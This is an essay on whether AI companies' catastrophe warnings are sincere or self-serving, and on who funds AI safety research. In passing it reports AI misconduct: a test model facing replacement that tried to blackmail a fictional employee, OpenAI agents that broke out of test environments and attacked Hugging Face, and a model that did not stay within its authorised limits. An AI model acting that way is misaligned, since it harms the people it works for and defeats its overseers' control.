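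Field suspects that unfamiliarity causes scepticism, but worry could instead be what leads people to read about the subject. The correlation between knowing the term and calling the risks overstated was also weak (−0.23). The safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded his survey, were by far the most worried group. Their careers depend on other people taking the risk seriously, so they too have a secondary interest.

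Alexander's best-known individual examples are Hinton and Bengio. He writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google for ten years until 2023, and Alexander himself mentions the resignation a few lines earlier. Hinton therefore belongs with the insiders who quit. Bengio fits the argument better, although he co-founded Element AI, a Montreal start-up that the software company ServiceNow bought in 2020. People who say they aren't worried can have a financial interest too. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried, and Alexander points out that he runs a $3 billion AI company.

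Individuals' published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe don't suggest that company heads exaggerate compared with independent scientists. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Amodei at 10–25% and Musk at 10–30%, close to Hinton at 10–20% and Bengio at 20%. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is above 80%. These numbers come from remarks that define the catastrophe differently, and they vary between sources. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), for example, gives Hinton's as 50%.

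People who left the companies are perhaps the best witnesses, because somebody who could earn more by keeping quiet has no obvious commercial reason to raise a false alarm. Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

In his resignation post, Coxon also claimed that executives sound less frightened in public than in private, the opposite of what the advertising charge implies. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in the post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, adding that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press. Evan Hubinger, who still works on safety at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles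 Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

Other staff have said much the same on camera. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

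Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, and safety staff are over-represented among them, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* on the Czech site SMARTmania. Mary Phuong, also of DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her. The interviews show that some insiders are sincerely afraid, but they don't show how many.

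### What company heads said before they had companies

Alexander's second argument is that the company heads were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei is the clearest case. On October 27, 2013, when he did not work in technology, he debated how to reduce the danger from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to campaign about that danger. The record of their conversation is 62 pages long.

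In July 2017, Amodei, then at OpenAI, told the 80,000 Hours podcast about a safety team of himself and one colleague. He also feared an arms race between developers and hoped that someone could get them to cooperate, which is close to what he proposed in 2026. Also in 2017, he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley told The New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Brockman, at least, did not think that talk of catastrophe and cooperation was good for business.

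Altman's record is less clear. In February 2015, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. He had no AI product to advertise then, though he may have had plans for one. He was already running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and by June he was helping to found OpenAI, which did not formally exist until that December.

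These early statements are strong evidence that neither man invented the danger to sell the products he has now, but they don't explain why each has stressed it at some times and not at others. The journalist Garrison Lovely traced the changes up to late 2024 in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*. In November 2023, Altman said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In September 2024, he published an essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" in which the only drawback he named was disruption to jobs. In October, Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go, partly to correct his reputation as a "doomer".

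This counts against the charge that the warnings are advertising. OpenAI announced $6.6 billion in new investment about a week after Altman's cheerful essay, so it evidently didn't need to frighten anyone to raise money. Lovely thinks the two men became more optimistic in public because of pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, although they may also have changed their minds.

The return of the warnings in September 2026 fits the advertising charge better, because both companies were preparing to sell shares. But it also came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which would have alarmed an honest executive too. We would expect a warning at about that time under either explanation, so we can't tell from the date which is right.

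Money can also have an effect without changing anyone's mind. People who expect AI to be extraordinarily powerful are more likely than others both to fear it and to start a company to build it. Investors then choose which of those companies to fund, much as Drezner's patrons choose among thought leaders.

### Most technology executives play the danger down

If frightening people helped sell AI, the executives with the most AI to sell should do it the most. Lovely reviewed statements by the heads of the largest technology firms and found mostly the opposite. When he wrote, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Musk was the only current head of a large technology firm who had explicitly said that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

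The others ranged from calm to dismissive. When asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. In 2023, Nadella said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI that can match people at most tasks, and Huang compared the technology with a microwave oven. Pichai was harder to classify, because he told an interviewer that humanity might lose control of the technology but did not emphasize the point.

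Lovely also retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* about a 2014 meeting between Zuckerberg and Musk. Zuckerberg wanted Musk to tone down his warnings because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. He apparently expected such warnings to bring regulation that would be bad for Facebook, which is the opposite of the assumption behind the charge about rivals.

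Some of this changed in September 2026, when Nadella endorsed careful pacing. Lovely's evidence is also stronger against the claim that the whole industry is conspiring than against a narrower claim about OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia earns more when companies train models faster, and Amazon sells to corporate customers who want reliable tools. A young company that has to persuade investors its product will transform the world could profit from a message that would only hurt Nvidia or Amazon.

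### What the warnings cost

Alexander's third argument is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb" as business. The record on legislation supports him on the charge about rivals. A company that wanted strict rules to protect it should have welcomed California's SB 1047, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. The milder law that followed, SB 53, places its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would do little to protect large companies from start-ups.

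But a company could want light rules that it helped to write. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal agency that tests AI models, told the Associated Press that the companies were promising to set the terms of their own audits and choose the evaluators, not asking for more oversight from his former agency. Stosz now works for an evaluation laboratory that has tested their models, so he knows the business and has a stake in it.

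Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, goes further, claiming that Amodei's associates would control all AI development through the auditing bodies. This implies that everyone in the safety movement is Anthropic's agent, which is hard to believe of people who spent October attacking the company's draft bill. The weaker charge, that companies use the danger to argue for rules they can accept, is quite consistent with that bill.

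Rolfes argues that the largest AI companies could gain a moat even without legislation, because investors, and suppliers such as Nvidia and Google, may come to see them as the safest ones to deal with. Smaller developers would then have trouble getting money and computing power.

Whatever they may gain from such warnings, the companies have also set back their own products. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters. Anthropic also delayed training by six weeks. These decisions suggest that the companies care about more than sales.

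Pausing or slowing development is weaker evidence of good faith than it seems, though, because an insincere company might do the same. OpenAI stopped training after its agents had repeatedly broken out of their test environments. Any company in that position would worry about lawsuits and criminal charges, whatever its head believed about extinction. The pause was also useful for public relations, since an OpenAI spokesperson cited it when the Associated Press asked about the companies' motives. The Hindustan Times columnist suspects that companies would lose little by slowing down because progress may have stalled anyway, but admits not knowing what happens inside the laboratories.

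The effect on investors is unclear. The same column says that AI stocks around the world slipped after the September warnings. This is only weak evidence against the charge that the warnings were advertising, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded yet. The fall was in other companies' shares, and it might even have made the two look better by comparison. Hot Air puts Anthropic's value when it listed at about $1.5 trillion. If a reputation for caution added 1% to that, it would be worth $15 billion. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether a six-week delay costs more or less than that.

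The warnings also annoyed the president. Trump wrote that Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", and his government, which has already banned Amodei's company from the Pentagon, can do it much more damage. Rolfes, however, thought the companies were looking ahead to the midterms, after which the political mood might change. Democrats did win both houses of Congress in November, so the warnings may have been a sensible bet even though they looked foolish in September.

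Stopping work on stronger models would be the largest sacrifice, and neither company has made it. Irving told Reuters that the companies overstate how much they need to coordinate, because each could stop on its own.

### A sincere belief can also pay

In June 2015, while he was co-founding OpenAI, Altman said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He may have been half joking, but the remark is consistent, because someone can believe that a technology is deadly and also expect to get rich from it.

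A warning can be sincere and still benefit the company that gives it, though much of the argument about motives assumes that only one of these can be true. Alexander shows fairly convincingly that the worry is sincere, and treats this as an answer to people who say that the companies benefit. But a sincere speaker can still have a conflict of interest, because that depends on his situation rather than his feelings. He has to decide when to speak, which dangers to stress and which remedy to propose, and money can affect those decisions without making him lie.

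Sincere people also shape their evidence to persuade. In 2025, Anthropic publicised a test in which its model, faced with replacement, tried to blackmail a fictional employee. One of the company's safety researchers later told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus in an interview that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", and wanted results that were "visceral" enough to affect people who had never thought about the problem (quoted in Willison, 2026). The researcher seems to have been trying to draw attention to a real danger, but an advertiser would have chosen an equally vivid example.

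Even if a company benefits from a warning, that doesn't prove the warning false either, and some of the critics accept this. Dossier grants that most people who warn about AI are sincere, and Goble writes that "a real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist".

Alexander's evidence about the early years makes it less likely that Amodei is lying, but it also weakens Alexander's side, because someone who has been warning since 2013 might well have continued whether or not the models turned out to be dangerous. Amodei's belief in 2013 can't have come from testing the systems he now sells, which did not exist yet. His later support for slowing down is more informative about today's risk, because he reached that position only between 2023 and 2026, after watching what the newer models did.

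## Who pays for AI safety research and advocacy?

A company head's warning is easier to believe once independent researchers have checked it, but those researchers need salaries and computing power. Much of their money comes from AI companies or from people who got rich in technology, some of whom own shares in those companies. Nobody has a reliable total for the field's funding, mainly because AI companies don't publish comparable accounts of what they spend on their own safety teams.

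### Safety teams inside the companies

In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team, which was to find ways of controlling AI smarter than people. Outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI kept this promise. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that it never received the promised share.

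Safety spending would be hard to count even if the companies published their full accounts. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, so an accountant could record the same salary under safety or product development.

OpenAI argues in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that laboratories like its own are best placed to do research that needs the most capable models and a lot of computing power, and that outsiders should explore ideas that may not fit "any one organization's roadmap". On this view, companies should pay for both kinds of research.

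### Company grants

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint fund for outside researchers in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives the fund's size as over $10 million and also lists four philanthropic donors, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but does not say how much each donor gave. OpenAI's nonprofit paid $1 million into the fund in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

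The AI Safety Fund's latest grants gave 11 recipients a total of more than $5 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025). The fund chose them from more than 100 proposals. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, received money for software that monitors AI agents for scheming, or secretly pursuing their own goals. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI. The fund had chosen the subjects in advance by requesting proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the testing of AI agents, and synthetic content.

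Some of this work is directly useful to the companies. The fund helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, which Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes as a way to find out whether AI could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. AI companies have since used the test on their own models.

Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, as the fund's independent administrator. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. This removed a layer between the companies and the researchers, though it isn't evidence that the companies wanted more control.

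Companies also pay individuals. For its 2026 fellowships, Anthropic offered early-career researchers $3,850 a week for four months, plus about $15,000 a month in computing power, to work on safety projects with its staff as mentors. OpenAI launched a $10 million grant programme for superalignment research in December 2023, and Observer lists a $950,000 superalignment grant to the University of California, Berkeley.

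### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could outspend everyone else in the field. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. That made the foundation the largest US charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

The OpenAI Foundation has given away very little of this so far. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit made grants of $7.6 million and received $4,433 in contributions in 2024. In 2025, it gave about $41 million. Of that, $40.5 million went to the 208 community organisations described in the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, which left roughly half a million dollars for everything else, including safety research.

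The sums grew in 2026. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, promised at least $1 billion within a year and announced that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, would run the "AI resilience" programme. By June, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. By December 4, it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to a Chinese news brief, 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

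None of these figures is a budget for AI safety research. The billion also covers medical research, jobs and community programmes. AI resilience includes making models safe, but also preventing engineered pandemics, protecting computer systems and studying AI's effects on young people. Zaremba did not say how much each would get. The foundation has also promised $25 billion for resilience and curing diseases, but WTOP News noted that it set no time frame.

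American law generally requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. The rule doesn't apply to it because it does not count as a private foundation. It also could not easily have raised that much, because at the end of 2025 almost all its wealth was in a company whose shares had no public market. Researchers who ask the foundation for money to test OpenAI's models are applying to the body that controls OpenAI.

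### Company money in a government programme

Companies give up more control when they pay into somebody else's programme. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI do what people intend. It started with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, as the British government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

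OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the £27 million total. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the organisers chose the 60 projects from more than 800 applications across 42 countries. The institute's team shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans, then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

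OpenAI wrote that its grant did not "influence the existing process" and only increased the number of projects the programme could afford. This is believable for the first round, because the proposals had already been through expert review. The UK AI Security Institute also sets the research topics. In *Our priority research areas*, it asks for ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and ways to design systems that don't attempt them.

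One of the 60 projects belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2025 call to ban superintelligence. The programme, which receives money from OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore supports one of the best-known people who want to stop what the two companies are building.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

Much of the money for independent safety research comes from Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

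Coefficient Giving has old ties to the two companies that Redwood's work most concerns. In 2017, it gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who then led it, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. He has reportedly since moved a stake worth more than $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle to reduce the conflict of interest. He would no longer profit from that stake personally, but his giving could still benefit from it.

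Tallinn led that 2021 investment round, which raised $124 million for Anthropic, and had invested early in DeepMind. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call for a ban. Evidently, a donor can own part of an AI company and also support people who want to halt its work.

The institute's largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who in 2021 gave it cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. Musk had funded its first research grants with $10 million in 2015.

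Companies can also pay for advocacy directly. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of the Public First network. Its founders and staff may eventually give far more. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all the founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match.

### What a stock listing would change

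Shares in an unlisted company are hard to turn into grants, because the owner has to find a buyer and usually needs the company's permission to sell. After a listing, owners can sell their shares to anybody on the stock market, though staff and early investors typically have to wait first, often for about six months.

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects this to add about $40 billion a year, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan points out that this is a projection from Coefficient's own model, which The Next Web could not verify. The projection covers giving to every cause, and nobody knows what share would go to AI safety.

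Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the value of the companies being scrutinized. This applies more to future funding than to Redwood's present grant, since Moskovitz made most of his fortune at Facebook and the software company Asana. For example, a foundation that held $10 billion of shares in one AI company and gave away 5% of its assets each year would give $500 million. If the shares fell by 40%, it would give only $300 million. A safety group that persuaded the government to delay the company's next model might therefore lower the share price and reduce its own funding.

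The foundation could avoid this by selling the shares soon after the listing and diversifying. Its grants would then hardly depend on the company, so the listing would have weakened its financial tie to the company. If the foundation kept the shares because it expected them to rise, or because the donor wanted to keep influence over the company, the tie would remain and the sums at stake could be much larger.

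### Who pays the critics

People who study AI's present harms have funders too. The AI Now Institute listed Google, Microsoft and DeepMind among its supporters in 2018 and has since relied on foundations. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. She started the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Open Society and the Kapor Center.

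In October 2025, ten foundations promised $500 million over five years for Humanity AI, an initiative that covers AI's effects on democracy, education, work and culture. That is far more than the AI Safety Fund has, though Humanity AI pays for many things besides research on harms. The ten include the Packard Foundation, which also gives to the AI Safety Fund, and the Omidyar Network, whose money comes from the founder of eBay. Technology fortunes therefore fund both sides of the argument over whether extinction or present harm deserves more attention.

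Opponents of regulation have the most obvious commercial support. Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in 2025, much of it from Andreessen's venture capital firm and from Brockman and his wife. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. Google and Amazon help pay for NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, trade groups that lobbied against California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Google also contributes to safety research.

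### Computing power, data and access

Some of the most valuable support is access to models, which never appears as a grant. A university team can have enough money for salaries and still be unable to study a leading model, because the company that developed it decides who may look inside. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that private laboratories now hold the data, computing power and engineering talent that such research requires. Universities therefore find it harder to reproduce or challenge the companies' results.

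Companies offer outsiders free credits for running their models, early access to unreleased versions, and sometimes data about how people use a product. The Alignment Project offers dedicated computing resources alongside grants that typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Credits are difficult to compare with cash because a company usually values them at the price it charges customers but may spend much less to provide them.

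Companies also sponsor the conferences where researchers present their work. Wang (2026), in *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences*, found corporate sponsors at 168 of 172 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. The study covers all of computer science and doesn't report how much sponsors paid, so it mostly shows that company money was already normal in the field that safety researchers come from.

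| Channel | Who pays | Who receives it | Amount | Who chooses the topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house safety teams | Each AI company | Its own staff | No comparable figures published | The company |
| AI Safety Fund | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors | Universities, nonprofits and firms | Over $10 million since October 2023 | The fund, through calls for proposals |
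| Anthropic fellowships | Anthropic | Early-career researchers | $3,850 a week each, plus computing power | Fellows and their Anthropic mentors |
| OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme | The foundation, from its stake in OpenAI | Outside organisations | Over $130 million close to approval in June 2026, for all four areas | The foundation sets the areas |
| Alignment Project | Governments, charities and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | 60 research projects | £27 million | The UK AI Security Institute sets priorities and applicants propose projects |
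| Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving, for example | Redwood Research, for example | $36 million in this case | The donor chooses the recipient and agrees the purpose |
| Credits and model access | AI companies | Evaluators and academics | No common way to value it | Researchers, within the access the company allows |

Adding up the amounts would give a meaningless total because some are promises and others are payments, they cover different periods, and several include money for work unrelated to AI safety. The same money can also be counted twice, once as a company's gift and again as part of a shared fund.

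### What happened with FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over company funding concerned FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, published it in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for the work. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and the best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. Epoch kept the problems private so that developers could not train their models on the answers.

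On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support. Many contributors learned about the funding only then, or in January, when a former Epoch contractor complained publicly that Epoch had not been open with the mathematicians. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six of the contributors had told her they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access to the problems. Most of the six were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

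Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that this was a mistake. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that a laboratory was paying, and had not named OpenAI. Its contract barred it from revealing the source of the money until around the time of the o3 announcement, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

Epoch explained later in January that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch would hold back. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

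There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But even without training on the problems, a company could use them to choose which version of a model to develop further, and that version would then tend to score higher on this test than on a new one. Epoch can check for this by comparing a model's score on the set of 50 with its score on the rest.

In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got a score of about 10%. That doesn't prove the first result was dishonest, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model with more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But for four months, outsiders had no independent score to compare with OpenAI's claim.

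Epoch promised to tell contributors at the start of future projects who was paying, who would have access to their work, and what it was for. It now discloses OpenAI's ownership and access. It kept the money and the arrangement, so it mostly changed what it told people.

### Payment for testing models

The nonprofit evaluator METR has a stricter rule: it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to models and computing credits. It relies on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme run by the conference organiser TED. Anthropic's October draft law would have allowed AI companies to pay evaluators for their work.

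Even when an evaluator refuses fees, a company can gain a say over its report by controlling access to information. When METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI shared sensitive information with it and required that OpenAI's communications and legal staff approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this condition in the report and said that none of its other published reports had needed such approval.

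## Does company money steer what safety research studies?

The FrontierMath dispute was about whether OpenAI's money had made a test score less trustworthy. Company money could also affect which questions researchers work on. That influence would be harder to catch than a slanted result, which another team can detect by repeating the work and getting a different answer.

### Sixty sound studies

Suppose an AI company pays for 40 safety studies, 36 on testing models before release and four on harms to people who use them. Public money pays for another 20, split evenly between the two topics, and all 60 studies are sound.

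| Funder | Testing before release | Harms in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Public | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Both | 46 | 14 | 60 |

A civil servant who reads all 60 papers finds more than three studies of testing for every study of the harms models cause in use. She learns a lot about how to test a model, and may conclude that the harms are minor, or that experts think so. Nobody has misled her, and checking the papers for mistakes would not correct that impression.

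The example doesn't show that 46 to 14 is the wrong split. The even split is just what the public funder chose, and if the next model could be catastrophic, perhaps almost all the money should be spent on testing. We can't call the company's influence a bias without some idea of what a good split would be, and researchers don't agree on one.

### How money can change the questions

The simplest way for a funder to steer research is to pay for some topics and not others. The AI Safety Fund did this openly when it asked for proposals on subjects it had already chosen. A funder can also steer research without choosing topics, by choosing which scientists to support. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection". Drug companies, for example, funded scientists whose methods tended to show that certain heart drugs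 were safe and effective. The funding helped those scientists become prominent, and their methods spread with them. The scientists didn't have to change their minds, just as nobody has to in Drezner's account of thought leaders and their patrons.

Funders may also favour true findings that draw attention away from their products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how Coca-Cola paid for research on obesity and lack of exercise, and how Facebook produced a study arguing that users were more responsible than its algorithm for political polarisation. An AI company could do the same by studying criminals who misuse its chatbot and neglecting customers who are harmed while using it as intended.

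Companies also control the data and the models, which limits what outsiders can study. In one current project, Meta is giving four selected laboratories data about its teenage users, but the researchers may not request the specific content they saw. The researchers can study, for example, how long a girl spends on Instagram, but not whether posts about dieting made her ill. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that only AI companies have the full logs of what people ask and how the systems answer. Many outsiders therefore run standard tests on public models, which they can do without the logs.

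Requiring approval before publication affects which questions researchers study as well as which findings they publish. Company scientists generally need permission to publish, and someone who expects a refusal may pick another project. Approval requirements can also affect outside researchers. When academics worked with Meta to study its effects on the 2020 American election, Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". OpenAI's right to approve METR's report on GPT-5 was narrower because it applied after the testing, but an evaluator who knows about such a condition may design tests with it in mind.

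The prospect of a company job can influence what researchers study before any company has funded their work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites a finding that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions move to industry. A doctoral student who hopes to join them has a reason to choose a topic that companies hire for. Some researchers later return to universities, where they edit journals and review other people's papers. It is plausible that students choose topics with company jobs in mind, but nobody seems to have measured how many do.

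Self-censorship is harder still to study, because a researcher who drops an idea leaves no record of it. Varma (2026), in *Corporate Influence as the Modern 'Thought Police' of AI Research*, argues that companies seldom need to punish dissent because they reward agreement so well. But Varma's cases of suppressed or self-censored work are about Chinese pressure on British universities, not AI. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a closer example. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company hid research on risks to children. They also said that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data about children using its virtual-reality headsets. Such advice could prevent research from starting. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

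Finally, a field's shared sense of what is important can influence people who have never dealt with a company. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* makes this point about medicine, and warns that interviews can miss the effect because researchers may not notice what influences them. In AI, prestige could be one source of this influence. Chesterman and Loy describe the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, half of which went to two scientists at Google DeepMind, as "quietly disorienting" for universities.

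Strauss and colleagues found that papers on generative AI from leading companies averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for papers from leading universities. If the 60 invented studies were cited at those rates, the 14 on harms in use would make up 23% of the papers but receive 15% of the citations. A student who judged importance by citations would see an even more lopsided field than the civil servant did.

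### What medicine has measured

Medicine has the best evidence on company funding because reports of drug trials usually name the sponsor and the trials are often similar enough to compare. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, which combines the results of medical studies. Those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

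Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the drug or device worked, according to the journal version of *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. At that rate, if 50 of 100 independent trials favoured a drug, about 64 of 100 sponsored trials would. Sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions agreed with their results less often than those of other trials, although only six papers had examined this. The reviewers found no clear difference for harmful side effects, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one.

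The sponsored trials did no worse on several standard checks of quality, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments at random. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the checks were missing some kind of industry bias. The choice of question may be part of the explanation. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview which found that most company-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. A well-run trial can therefore produce a favourable result by showing that a new pill beats a sugar pill, without testing whether it beats the cheaper pill doctors already prescribe.

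Some differences are even larger in food research. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer funded the study. None of the 16 experiments funded entirely by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 others.

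These figures cover the results of research. The main source on how companies influence the choice of questions is *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018), a review of 36 studies from several industries. Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion* reported that 19 of the studies showed companies favouring research on things they could sell. Medical companies paid for work on drugs and devices, and food companies preferred research on single nutrients to research on whole diets, since a manufacturer can add a vitamin to a cereal and advertise it. Of the other 17 studies, seven examined internal company documents and ten asked researchers about their experience. Fabbri and colleagues concluded that corporate interests can drive research away from the questions that matter most for public health.

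The 19 studies show that companies and other funders pay for different research, but not that company money changed what anyone else studied. The internal documents are better evidence of a cause, because they record what companies were trying to do. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether ties with industry have skewed university research overall. Medicine therefore provides strong evidence that sponsored studies reach different answers, but weaker evidence that sponsors redirect a whole field.

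### Tobacco and soft drinks

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), the best-known comparison between technology and tobacco companies, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argued that large technology companies fund universities for much the same reasons as tobacco companies did. Both wanted to look socially responsible, to influence universities' events and decisions as well as individual scientists' research plans, and to find academics who might be useful to them.

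The comparison with tobacco is useful because it shows how companies can steer research without fraud. Tobacco companies funded research that supported their interests and suppressed research that did not, according to *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the companies also promoted work on the link between asbestos and lung cancer. That link is real and the research was valuable, but it suited the companies because it gave people something else to blame.

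The comparison with tobacco companies fails most obviously because those companies denied for decades that their product was killing people, while the heads of some AI companies say publicly that theirs might. No tobacco company asked its whole industry to make cigarettes more slowly for the sake of public health. A company that wanted to hide the danger of advanced AI would not pay staff to look for deception in its own models and then publish what they found.

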